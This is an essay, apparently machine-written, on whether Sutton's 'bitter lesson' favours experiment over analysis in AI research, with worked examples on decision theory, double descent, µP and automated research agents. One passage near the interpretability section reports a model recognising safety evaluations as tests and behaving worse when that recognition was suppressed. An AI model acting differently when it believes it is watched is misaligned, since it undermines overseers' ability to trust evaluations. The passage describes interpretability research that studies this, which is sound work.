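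### "Search", "learning" and "discover"

When Patel asked Sutton what the scalable method was, he answered that you learn from experience: "You try things, you see what works." He was describing an agent, which should act, observe what happens and adjust, without a teacher to supply the right answers. His examples are squirrels and infants waving their hands about. He also insists that the agent must have a goal, because without one nothing counts as better or worse. Quoted alone, his words could be mistaken for advice to researchers to run experiments and keep whatever succeeds.

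Sutton writes in the essay that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us", where "them" refers to good approximations of the outside world, whose complexity he thinks is endless. By "our methods" he means the search and learning algorithms inside the agent. He wants people to supply these algorithms and the algorithms to find the approximations, but he leaves open how people should come up with the algorithms. A reader who takes "our methods" to mean research methods will read the sentence as advice to researchers to rely on systematic trials and distrust their own judgement.

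The word "discover" causes the same confusion when Sutton asks for agents that can discover "like we can." People discover by trial, by calculation, and by combining the two, as Baum's group did, so an agent that discovered as people do would presumably use both trial and calculation.

Chess programming uses two very different kinds of search. Stockfish searches through moves, while its developers use Fishtest to search through changes to the program. When someone says that search beat knowledge in chess, they mean the search through moves. The success of that search is not evidence that testing thousands of small changes works better than thinking carefully about a few.

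Even a researcher who modelled herself on Sutton's ideal agent would plan as well as try things. He told Patel that such an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model of what will happen if it takes a given action. The model lets it compare two routes without travelling both. When one of the hosts at Sequoia Capital objected that people cannot learn to launch rockets purely from experience, because they have to think the launch through beforehand, Sutton agreed that "you have to be able to plan" and to imagine. He thinks AI researchers have barely begun to build agents that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Human researchers already do this, and when they do it to think through an experiment, they are doing analysis.

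### "Theory" and the dispute over decision theory

The bitter lesson is a warning against building a theory of the task, such as a grammar of English, into the system. People who call it a victory over "theory" can easily extend it to theories of learning, such as convergence proofs, and sometimes to mathematics in general.

This happened in March 2026, when readers of the forum Hacker News discussed *Why We Stopped Using the Mathematics That Works*, an essay on gfrm.in about decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. The essay, by a writer who had spent a decade in a statistics department, argued that mainstream AI had abandoned decision theory for reasons unconnected with its merits. It said the people who understood decision theory "didn't lose their arguments. They lost their audience." After a deep neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest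 by 9.8 percentage points, money, students and prestige moved to deep learning.

In the copy of the discussion on hckrnws, one commenter summed this up as "the author is annoyed at the Bitter Lesson". Another, asked whether the lesson meant that money beats mathematics, replied that "trying to figure out how to build an intelligence always loses" to brute force with more computation. That could mean that systems built around a theory of the mind lose to systems that learn with more computation, which is close to Sutton's view, or that researchers who try to understand how to build intelligent systems lose to researchers who don't. A third commenter objected that nobody adds computation mindlessly, since the architecture, the data and the training strategy all matter, and an AI researcher from the 1960s with a modern data centre would not produce an LLM very quickly.

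In *Reflections on AI's Bitter Lesson and the Decline of Decision Theory*, slygent reports not having read *The Bitter Lesson* when writing the essay. A follow-up, *The Bitter Lesson Has No Utility Function*, maintains that "decision theory belongs to neither camp" in Sutton's contest between built-in knowledge and computation.

Whether this is right depends on what a decision-theoretic agent contains. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a correct answer and is 60% sure of the answer it has. It could consult a search tool first, but would lose 2 points for doing so. If the tool would raise its chance of being right to 75%, the expected gain is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points, so the agent should answer without it. If the tool would raise the chance to 85%, the gain is 2.5 points, and the agent should consult it. The agent can estimate how reliable the tool is by counting its successes and failures.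 If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then sees 8 successes and 2 failures, its estimate is 9/12, or 75%. The essay reports that its own agent, built from calculations of this kind, beat one made with LangChain, a popular toolkit for LLM agents, by 120 points on what the essay calls a toy benchmark.

The rule for weighing cost against gain contains no knowledge of any task, so the bitter lesson is not an argument against it. Sutton would not object to stating the agent's goal either. He told Patel that the reward is arbitrary, whether it is winning at chess or finding nuts, and that an agent without a goal has no way to tell right from wrong. But a programmer who typed in how reliable each tool was for each kind of question would be building in domain knowledge, and the bitter lesson would apply. The essay is therefore right about decision theory itself, but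 some ways of applying it would be among the methods that Sutton expects to lose.

The commenters also had a point, because the author did dispute Sutton's history, even if the rest of the essay is about something else. Right after describing how badly a deep network had beaten the older methods at recognising images, the author wrote that those methods had not stopped working. Another commenter found that one mistake in a Bayesian calculation can ruin the result, whereas a neural network is less sensitive to noise. In the discussion of the follow-up, Paul Houle saw no boundary to defend, because decision theory links computation to action whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them. For example, a model that predicts market prices becomes a trading strategy when someone adds a rule for how much to bet.

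### Sutton on how to do research

Eighteen years before *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2001) criticised AI researchers in a short note, *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, for coming to admire complex systems that worked well mainly because the designers had some insight into one particular problem. He called this part of an "anti-theoretic, or 'engineering stance'", which is open to any way of solving a problem. Whatever the merits of this stance as engineering, he wrote, in AI "it matters how the system was made". A system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. He did not mention the falling price of computation in this early version of the argument.

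Here Sutton blames built-in knowledge on researchers who care too little about theory and too much about whether a system works. Someone who accepts anything that works will accept expert rules, since by Sutton's own account they always help at first. But "theory" is ambiguous in this note as well, and could mean either mathematical results about learning or general principles for building a system that maintains its own knowledge. The rest of the note is about principles and contains no mathematics, so it is better evidence against accepting whatever works than in favour of proofs.

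Three days later, Sutton proposed such a principle in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He argued that an AI system has to be able to check what it knows without help from people, because otherwise it can neither build up its knowledge nor keep it correct. Deep Blue could check its choice of move by searching ahead to see what position the move led to, but it could not check its scoring of positions, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring. A hand-built database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but the system cannot check whether that is true, so people have to correct its mistakes. Sutton concluded that such systems would stay brittle and could never become really large.

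He began the note by conceding a point to people who prefer results to talk. It is "a bit unseemly", he wrote, for a researcher to claim a special insight into how the field should proceed, and he asked why such a person does not just pursue the idea and show what comes of it. He still saw a role for "assessing and analyzing the field as a whole". His principle also gives the experiment-first norm some indirect support. If an agent's beliefs become unreliable when it cannot check them, a research group's beliefs probably do too. Researchers therefore have good reason to test their claims, which is the weak version of the norm, but they can still analyse a question before testing it.

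Sutton ends *The Bitter Lesson* with a different reason for leaving human discoveries out. He writes that building them in "only makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". For most of the essay he judges methods by how well they eventually perform, but here he is concerned with understanding. A program full of Go proverbs might play well without teaching its builders much about how anyone discovers a Go proverb. This reason would still hold if computation stopped getting cheaper. It also counts against the strong version of the preference for experiment, whose supporters would be satisfied with the working program.

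Sutton made a related complaint to Patel, calling LLMs "not a good way to do science". People have trained them on so much data that nobody knows what information they already had, so it is hard to say why they get an answer right. When Patel cited their success at Olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that the question was why they succeeded. Like Rahimi and Recht, he wants controlled conditions. He also argued that when a network generalises well to new situations, the credit belongs to the researchers, who "fiddle with it" until it does. He sees this trial and error as a sign that the field lacks an algorithm that would make networks generalise well by themselves.

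Following results can also keep researchers away from the hardest problems. In *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), published by the Alberta AI research institute Amii, Sutton complained that researchers "focus on what they can do instead of noticing what they can't do". His own programme starts from something that current systems can't do. His 2022 Alberta Plan has twelve steps, and he told Sequoia Capital that the second, deep networks that never stop learning, might be the most important because it would make the others possible.

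Sutton bases the method for this step on a diagnosis of backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. The weights start out random, and Sutton thinks that training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation therefore keeps adding new units with random weights, which ordinary training then tests for usefulness. He also wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would then hardly change with each new example, so the network would not overwrite what it had already learned. A researcher who only wanted the best score this month would have had little reason to look for these methods.

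In other remarks, Sutton favours experiment. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go without any human games, made him feel vindicated, but he told Sequoia Capital that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. The experiment settled for him a question that decades of thinking about learning had not. He also told Patel that he had not expected neural networks to be so effective at language. When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once AI systems could do the research, Sutton answered, "who cares about that?" He called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not apply to the next seventy years. He believes it because of the results people got when they built systems, and he is ready to give it up if later results contradict it.

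Sutton gives current results less weight when choosing what to work on. He told Patel that he is content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades, and that he reassures himself by looking at what people in many disciplines have thought about the mind. In 2003, when interest in AI was low, he took a job at the University of Alberta and committed to reinforcement learning. When Sequoia Capital asked what had given him the conviction, he said he was "just doubling down on what I was always thinking".

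## The argument from failed insight and the complexity of minds

A careful reader can still use *The Bitter Lesson* to defend experiment over analysis, but has to add steps that Sutton does not take. Of the two arguments closest to his text, one starts from the long record of researchers whose ideas about a task lost to methods that relied on computation, and the other starts from his remark that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex.

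### Why researchers might distrust their own insight

Sutton writes that building knowledge into an agent is "personally satisfying to the researcher", even though it fails in the long run. The first argument turns this into advice:

1. Researchers' insight has repeatedly lost to methods that rely on computation.
2. Researchers keep relying on insight anyway, because they find it satisfying.
3. So a researcher's sense of understanding a problem is a poor guide to what will work.
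4. Analysis depends on that sense of understanding, and experiments do not.
5. So researchers should distrust analysis and run experiments.

Sutton asserts the first two statements, and anyone who uses the argument has to defend the other three. Nielsen agrees with Sutton about the psychology, writing that people like to understand things from first principles and so confuse the approach they would enjoy with the one that would work best. But enjoyment doesn't make an idea wrong, since mathematicians enjoy correct proofs too. It does give researchers a reason to get an outside check on any work they like doing, including experiments, since some people enjoy watching a test score go up.

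The larger problem is that the word "insight" changes meaning. In Sutton's history, it means knowledge of chess, Go, speech or images, but in the advice it also covers knowledge of how learning methods behave. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that researchers reason about learning as badly as they reasoned about chess, and Sutton's four cases give no evidence for that.

### Nielsen's advice to proceed empirically

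Nielsen ends his response to Sutton with advice that resembles this argument's conclusion, "You need to proceed empirically", but his reasons are different. He complains that "ultimately", in Sutton's claim about which methods win, could mean 5 years or 100, so nobody can use the claim to decide what to build now. He guesses, without claiming any evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when people build in known symmetries.

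Nielsen also doubts that Sutton's cases are a fair sample, because people tend to count a problem as AI only if explicit human understanding has failed to solve it. This leaves out many problems that such understanding has solved. His example is factoring, the problem of finding which whole numbers multiply to give a large number. Trying every possible value of the smaller factor of a 129-digit number would take about 10⁶⁴ divisions. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance worked out from number theory in 1981, needs very roughly 10¹⁸ steps. If computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would take about 300 years to make up the difference.

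Nielsen recommends experiment because he considers the bitter lesson a useful heuristic, not a reliable argument. Nobody can deduce whether built-in knowledge, computation or a mixture will work best on a particular problem, so people have to try them. Someone who treats Sutton's claim as a settled law can't use this reasoning, because they think they already know the answer.

### Years spent on Bayesian machine learning

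Garriga-Alonso offers more relevant evidence, because the ideas that disappointed him were about learning itself. Ordinary training produces a single setting of a network's weights. A Bayesian method assigns probabilities to many settings and takes a weighted average of their predictions. If a setting with probability 0.7 predicts a 90% chance of rain, and one with probability 0.3 predicts a 20% chance, the weighted average is 69%. Philosophers have elegant arguments for reasoning this way. According to the Dutch book argument, for example, anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

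As a young researcher, Garriga-Alonso believed that such difficult mathematics would give him access to truths that few others had. He spent years learning nearly every technique in the field before he understood why the approach would never work, and he felt that he "had been lied to, scammed". He sees little evidence that Bayesian networks outperform ordinary ones. He had entered the field partly because of PILCO, a program that learned a model of its surroundings and kept track of its own uncertainty. PILCO was then the only successful program of its kind, and its success was hardly ever repeated.

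His account doesn't mention Sutton, so it supports the preference for experiment independently of the bitter lesson. It shows that an idea backed by a proof of optimality can still waste years of a capable person's time. But the optimality arguments assume that the learner starts from sensible prior beliefs and does the averaging exactly, and nobody can do either for a large neural network. Analyzing early on whether those conditions held might have saved him some of those years, and so might a few early experiments.

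### What classical theory got wrong about large networks

The best evidence that researchers reason badly about learning comes from the question of how large a network should be. Suppose that people train the same kind of model on many different training sets and compare its predictions for one input. Its bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how widely the predictions scatter. Then:

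average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If the true value is 10 and three models predict 7, 9 and 11, the average prediction is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The noise term is zero here because the true value is exact.

Classical textbooks combined this formula with the assumption that a small model has high bias because it cannot capture the pattern in the data, while a large one has high variance because it can fit accidental patterns in its training set. This implies that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new data should fall and then rise in a U-shape. Larger neural networks tend to generalise better, however, which Nguyen lists among the features of deep learning that contradict classical intuition.

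In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to a pattern that others had already noticed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how the error first follows the U-shape, then peaks and falls again as the number of parameters keeps growing. The peak comes roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

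Statisticians can calculate the effect for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Suppose a model with p parameters is fitted to 100 training examples with unrelated features and a noise variance of 1, using the smallest weights whenever several settings fit equally well. Its variance is about p/(100 − p) when p is below 100 and about 100/(p − 100) when p is above 100.

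| Parameters | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, there is hardly any choice about how to fit the noisy data, and the fit usually needs very large weights. With 1,000 parameters, there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across many parameters. The formula is correct, but the calculation shows that the classical reasoning was wrong to assume that variance keeps rising with the number of parameters. The calculation does not prove that larger models are always better, because bias depends on the task.

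Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent rarely appears in practice. Engineers normally use methods that discourage extreme fits, such as stopping training early, and these remove the peak. Studies of language models at increasing sizes generally don't show it. Those studies still contradict the classical prediction, because the error keeps falling as the networks grow.

Statistical learning theory contains a more careful claim than the textbook curve. It measures the richness of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule picks a point on a line and labels everything to its right "cat" and everything else "not cat". These rules can label a single example either way. But given two examples, they can't label the left one "cat" and the right one "not cat", so their VC dimension is 1. The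 main theorem is that if the VC dimension is finite and there are enough random examples, the rule that fits them best will very probably do almost as well on new data as the best rule in the set.

The theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is roughly the square root of d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. With a million examples and a VC dimension of 10,000, the bound is about 0.1. With a VC dimension of 100 million, it is 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a very large network, but this doesn't imply that the network will fail. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, adds that the guarantee is relative to the chosen set of rules. A simpler set has a better guarantee, but even its best rule may be poor. He accepts that the theory seems badly equipped to explain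 why deep networks generalise so well.

Many researchers took the lack of a guarantee as a warning against large networks, and experiments proved them wrong. This does count against analysis, especially against applying a theorem's lesson beyond the conditions it was proved for. Such extensions should be tested.

Experiments can also lead researchers into dead ends. Jeffares and van der Schaar group double descent with two other surprising experimental results. In grokking, a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, but this happens mainly on small artificial datasets. The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a large network contains a much smaller one that could be trained alone to the same accuracy, but nobody has found a practical way to identify it in advance. The papers that introduced the three phenomena had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. Jonathan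 Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, no longer thinks people should work on it.

### What theory of learning has predicted

Some theories of learning have done well when tested, which would rarely happen if researchers reasoned about learning as badly as they did about chess. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for training a simplified deep network that can only add and multiply by its weights. Under certain starting conditions, the network learns each pattern in the data separately, at a speed proportional to the amount of the pattern it has already learned times the amount left to learn. A pattern four times as strong takes about a quarter of the time, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks are too complicated to solve this way, but they also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

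The theory of step sizes has a more mixed history. Suppose a network has one weight, x, and its error is ½ax², where a is the sharpness, or how steeply the error curves upward. Each training step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if a is less than 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1. With a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5 and the error shrinks. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weight swings back and forth across zero, farther each time.

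In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using the full dataset at each step and found that sharpness usually rises until it is close to the limit of 2/η and then stays there. The limit came from the theory, but it was surprising that training didn't collapse there. Alex Damian and colleagues then explained that, on a more realistic error surface, the swings push the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Simon and colleagues report that later work built on this explanation closely predicts the path of the weights.

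A third success has saved engineers money. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, so engineers had to search for it again at every size. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied networks as their width goes to infinity and found only two sensible ways to adjust the learning rates and starting weights. The neurons' responses hardly change during training under one, while under the other they keep changing and the network can learn new features.

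Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, its weights hardly move, because a tiny change in them already has a large effect. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights have to move much further, and they line up with the three neurons of the target. Yang and Hu's rules for the second kind of training are called µP. Under µP the best learning rate stays almost the same at every width, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Yang and colleagues (2022) did this for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their model beat the published one of the same size, and the search for good settings used 7% as much compute as the full training run.

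µP is the useful result that Garriga-Alonso grants to the theory of infinitely wide networks, although he holds that results which emerge only at infinity are usually worthless.

Simon and colleagues argue from cases like these that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, without tracking every weight. They want theory to work alongside experiment, with experiments checking every major step. They admit that theory still plays little part in the daily work of training networks. Nobody can yet derive the exponents in the scaling laws from a description of the data and the network, and the mathematics behind µP doesn't fully explain why it works so well at realistic widths. *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 response to their paper, reports that most people who build AI systems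 are pessimistic about deep learning theory, as are academics who used to work on it.

Simon and colleagues collect successes and Garriga-Alonso lists mostly failures, so we can't tell from either how often theories of learning fail. But such theories can make precise predictions that hold up in large networks, unlike the knowledge of chess and phonetics that Sutton describes. This is enough to reject a general rule of distrusting analysis, though there is still good reason to test its predictions.

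### Sutton's history as a piece of analysis

Sutton supports the bitter lesson with analysis. He selects four cases, finds a common pattern, explains it by the falling price of computation, and predicts that the pattern will continue. Someone who distrusted all analysis would have to distrust this too. A defender might fairly answer that the history of AI is a long series of trials and that Sutton only explains the results, but explaining them is still analysis.

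Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to check part of the pattern by counting. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five criteria: learning over hand engineering, search over rules of thumb, scalability with computation, generality, and "fundamental principles" of mathematics and computation. Yousefi and Collins then compared each paper's total score with its citations.

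Average scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the average score for search did not. Papers with higher total scores also tended to get more citations, though the strength of this relationship varied widely by year. The total score explained 17% of the variation in log citations in 2015, 13% in 2017 and 0.2% in 2021. Each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations in 2015 and 20% more in 2017. Yousefi and Collins write that the score explained more than 15% of the variation in "some later years", but in their results it did so only in 2015.

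The study is good evidence that computer vision researchers increasingly described their work in terms of learning and scale, but much weaker evidence that such methods perform better, because citations measure attention. No human experts checked the scores, and the language models may have learned which papers became famous. The 2024 citations cover only a few weeks, because the conference takes place in June and Yousefi and Collins collected the citations in July.

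They also did not measure whether researchers worked by experiment or by analysis. An abstract that presents a general method can score highly whether researchers found the method by trial or by proof. The closest measure of analysis is the score for fundamental principles, which is higher for work that uses statistical learning theory and proofs of convergence. With the other scores held fixed, papers that scored higher on it had fewer citations in 19 of the 20 years, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. This does not show that analysis earns fewer citations than experiment, because the score contrasts mathematical principles with imitation of the brain, and the three language models hardly agreed on it. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for the learning over engineering score.

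### The complexity of minds

The second argument starts from Sutton's statement that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex":

1. The contents of minds are irredeemably complex.
2. A network that has learned to do what minds do has contents of similar complexity.
3. People can understand only what they can describe fairly simply.
4. So people cannot understand trained networks, and can only test them.

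Sutton concludes instead that researchers should not build simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries into their agents. An agent can still learn such things for itself, and people can still study what it has learned.

The argument also conflates what a network contains with how it learns. The recipe for training a network is short, consisting of an architecture, a dataset, a goal and a rule for updating the weights. It produces billions of weights, and people may never be able to say what most of them do. But the calculations about step size and µP do not require that knowledge, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery requires learning methods simple enough for people to design. It would be hard to follow if complex contents also made the learning process impossible to understand.

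Simon and colleagues compare the study of learning to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained network do what. They look for features, which are internal patterns that represent something recognisable, such as a language or a place, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features affect each other. The argument from complexity is most plausible in this field. Nguyen suspects that some of a network's computations may have no short description that a person could follow, and notes that several explanations often fit the same behaviour equally well.

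Still, what networks learn is not arbitrary. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Something in the data or in how such networks learn must be pushing them towards the same solution, and researchers can hope to find out what. How similar networks are internally is less certain, because it depends on how researchers measure similarity.

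People who distrust theory can also take part in this work. Garriga-Alonso, for example, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

Besides testing a trained network from the outside, researchers can already use tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text. These translations can be wrong, so researchers have to test them, for example by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as one would expect from the text.

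Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says the team now tests its methods on tasks that have measurable results and were chosen to stand in for real safety problems. This change brings interpretability closer to the weak version of the preference for experiment, in which researchers test what they claim to understand.

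The complexity that the argument starts from would also be a problem for testing alone. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs. A standard calculation puts its error rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, but only for inputs chosen in the same way. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. Such a classifier would get an excellent score on a test made up of cows in fields. To suspect a problem, someone has to wonder whether the classifier is using the grass, which is a question about what it has learned.

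The difficulty is greater when the system can recognise a test. One of Nanda's examples is work by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote during safety evaluations that it was probably being tested. Its good behaviour in those evaluations might therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers identified internal activity associated with recognising a test, and when they suppressed it, the model sometimes behaved worse. The experiment required some understanding of the model's internals.

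## The argument that research is itself a search

The bitter lesson can also support experiment over analysis by analogy, with the researcher in the place of the agent:

1. Inside agents, search and learning that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge.
2. Research is also a search. A researcher proposes an idea, tries it, keeps it or drops it, and proposes another.
3. So as computation grows, research should rely on more trials and less human judgement.

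Those who replied to Sutton's 26-word version that it covers how people work may have had something like this argument in mind. The argument requires only that trials can replace judgement and keep getting cheaper, so it can hold even if researchers reason well about learning.

Much research does look like a search, and the testing of changes to Stockfish on Fishtest is almost purely one. But the programs that won at chess and Go were selective about the moves they tried. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so an exhaustive search four moves ahead would have to examine nearly 4 billion sequences. AlphaZero uses a learned policy and value function to narrow its search. In the match with Stockfish that its makers published in 2018, it examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. It won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

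In research, taste plays the role of AlphaZero's policy and value function. The analogy with AlphaZero therefore favours many trials guided by good judgement, as long as that judgement is learned rather than written in by hand. Sutton's history supports at most the conclusion that research should rely less on human judgement, not that it should rely less on judgement of any kind.

### Computation as the limit on research

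The analogy matters most if a shortage of trials holds research back, as Pandey (2025) says it does in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*. He writes that research is "compute-bound" and that anyone who sets a few agents to run pretraining experiments will soon run out of chips. He concludes that AI can't speed itself up indefinitely by writing better code, because someone has to test each improvement. He would rather use AI to expand the supply of computation and energy. His company, Periodic Labs, is building an automated laboratory in which a language model might propose a new superconductor, robots would make it, and the measured result would train the model.

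Pandey complains that researchers still work on algorithms, architectures and data as if nobody had discovered scaling laws. He does not tell them to run experiments without thinking first, and his premise hardly supports that advice, because if trials are scarce, researchers should choose them carefully.

In *what if we make research compute-bound?*, a post from June 2026, Saponati applies a distinction from computer engineering to research. A program is compute-bound if the hardware spends most of its time calculating, and memory-bound if it spends most of its time moving data around. He suspects that much of science is memory-bound, because a paper records the path that worked and leaves out the failures, which other laboratories then repeat. Agents that log every experiment could fix this. More computation would then let researchers explore more branches of the search, repeat more runs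 and test more baselines.

Saponati also calls research taste "the efficiency of the scientific algorithm". He warns that a badly run loop can use unlimited computation and produce no knowledge, because its experiments don't distinguish between the possible explanations. On this view, progress is the product of taste and the number of trials, so a laboratory with ten times the computation loses ten times as much by choosing experiments badly.

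Jiaxin Wen, who studies automated research, put the case for trials more carefully in May 2026, arguing that human taste wins only when compute is scarce. His own work shows what can happen when compute is plentiful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model only matches its weaker teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

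According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a score of 0.23. Copies of Claude working as agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in model use and training.

The problem was unusually well suited to trial and error. The two models had only 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, so experiments took little compute, and a single number showed whether an idea had worked. Wen and colleagues say they have far more research directions than researchers to pursue them. The agents also worked for many more hours than two people can in a week. The result is good evidence that many small trials can beat expert judgement, but it does not show how well the agents would have done with as few trials as the humans ran.

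### A thousand ideas

A hypothetical example shows how the value of taste depends on the number of trials available. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas work, and a research group has compute for 100 runs. If it picks ideas at random, it finds 2 good ones on average. Now suppose the group has an imperfect forecast that flags 60% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. The forecast flags 12 good ideas and 98 bad ones. Testing 100 of these 110 candidates finds about 11 good ideas on average, while random picks would need about 545 runs to find as many.

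With compute for all 1,000 runs, blind testing finds all 20, while a group that tests only the flagged ideas misses 8. The group can avoid this loss by testing the flagged ideas first and then the others.

| Runs | Blind testing | Flagged ideas only | Flagged ideas first, then the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 300 | 6 | 12 | 13.7 |
| 600 | 12 | 12 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

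With more than 600 runs, a group that uses its forecast to discard ideas does worse than one that tests blindly. A group that uses its forecast only to decide which ideas to test first does at least as well on average as the blind group, for any number of runs, if the forecast is better than chance and takes no resources to make.

Forecasts also take resources, though. Suppose each one takes a tenth of the resources of a run. The group can then forecast about 476 ideas and test the 52 or so that it flags, which finds nearly 6 good ones. That is fewer than the 11 it finds when forecasts take no resources, but still almost three times as many as blind testing finds. Forecasting is no longer worthwhile when it takes about half the resources of running the experiment. The advice to just do the experiment is therefore right for a researcher who spends three weeks analysing an idea that she could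 test in an afternoon.

Taste also helps more when there are more ideas to choose from. With 10,000 ideas, of which 200 work, 100 blind runs still find only 2. But the group can now be stricter about which ideas it tests. If it flags only the ideas it feels surest about, say 20% of the good ones and 1% of the bad, it has 138 candidates, of which 40 are good, and 100 runs find about 29. With 1,000 ideas, the same standard would have flagged only about 14, leaving most of the runs unused.

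"Scarce" in Wen's claim therefore has to mean scarce compared with the number of ideas worth trying. AI agents increase the supply of both compute and ideas. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, report that agents can propose many more experiments than they have the compute to run. If the number of ideas grows as fast as the supply of chips, compute will stay scarce in this sense, and taste will stay valuable however much compute there is.

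However, adding good ideas is harder than just adding more ideas. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) points out that running an agent twice doesn't produce twice as many discoveries. It estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but could not find two weeks' worth by trying again. It compares the agent to a robot that picks only the low apples, leaving none for a second robot of the same kind.

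Noisy results make blind testing look worse. Suppose a run detects a working idea 80% of the time, and wrongly reports success for 5% of the ideas that don't work. Testing all 1,000 ideas then gives 16 real successes and 49 false ones. Testing only the 110 flagged ideas gives about 10 real successes and 5 false ones. The blind tester can eliminate most of the false successes by retesting all 65 apparent ones, but this takes more runs, and a researcher who doesn't know how noisy her results are won't realise she needs to do it.

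### How well people and models forecast experiments

The forecast in the example was invented, but Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured real ones in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and chose a mid-ranking solution to each as a starting point. Three language models each proposed four changes to that solution, then two further changes to each of the four results. That made 12 ideas per model per competition, or 288 in total. Each model wrote and ran the code for its own ideas. To get both gains and losses, the researchers asked for changes that would improve the score in half the cases and plausible changes that would worsen it in the other half.

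Bansal and colleagues then gave five models the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the new code, and asked them to predict the new score. They dropped 19 ideas whose runs failed or that lacked a usable prediction, and compared the remaining predictions with the results. They measured each change in score in units of σ, the typical spread of outcomes for that competition.

| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Right direction | Share of the best idea's gain from the top-ranked idea |
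|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | about 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve and measuring gains from the average idea. It equals the square root of R², so even a forecaster that explains half the variation picks ideas fairly well. The forecasts would help less where good ideas are rare. If Opus 5.5 were right about 82% of good ideas and 82% of bad ones in the 1,000-idea case, it would flag about 16 good ideas and 176 bad ones. Testing 100 of the flagged ideas would then find 8 or 9 good ones, which is still four times as many as blind testing finds.

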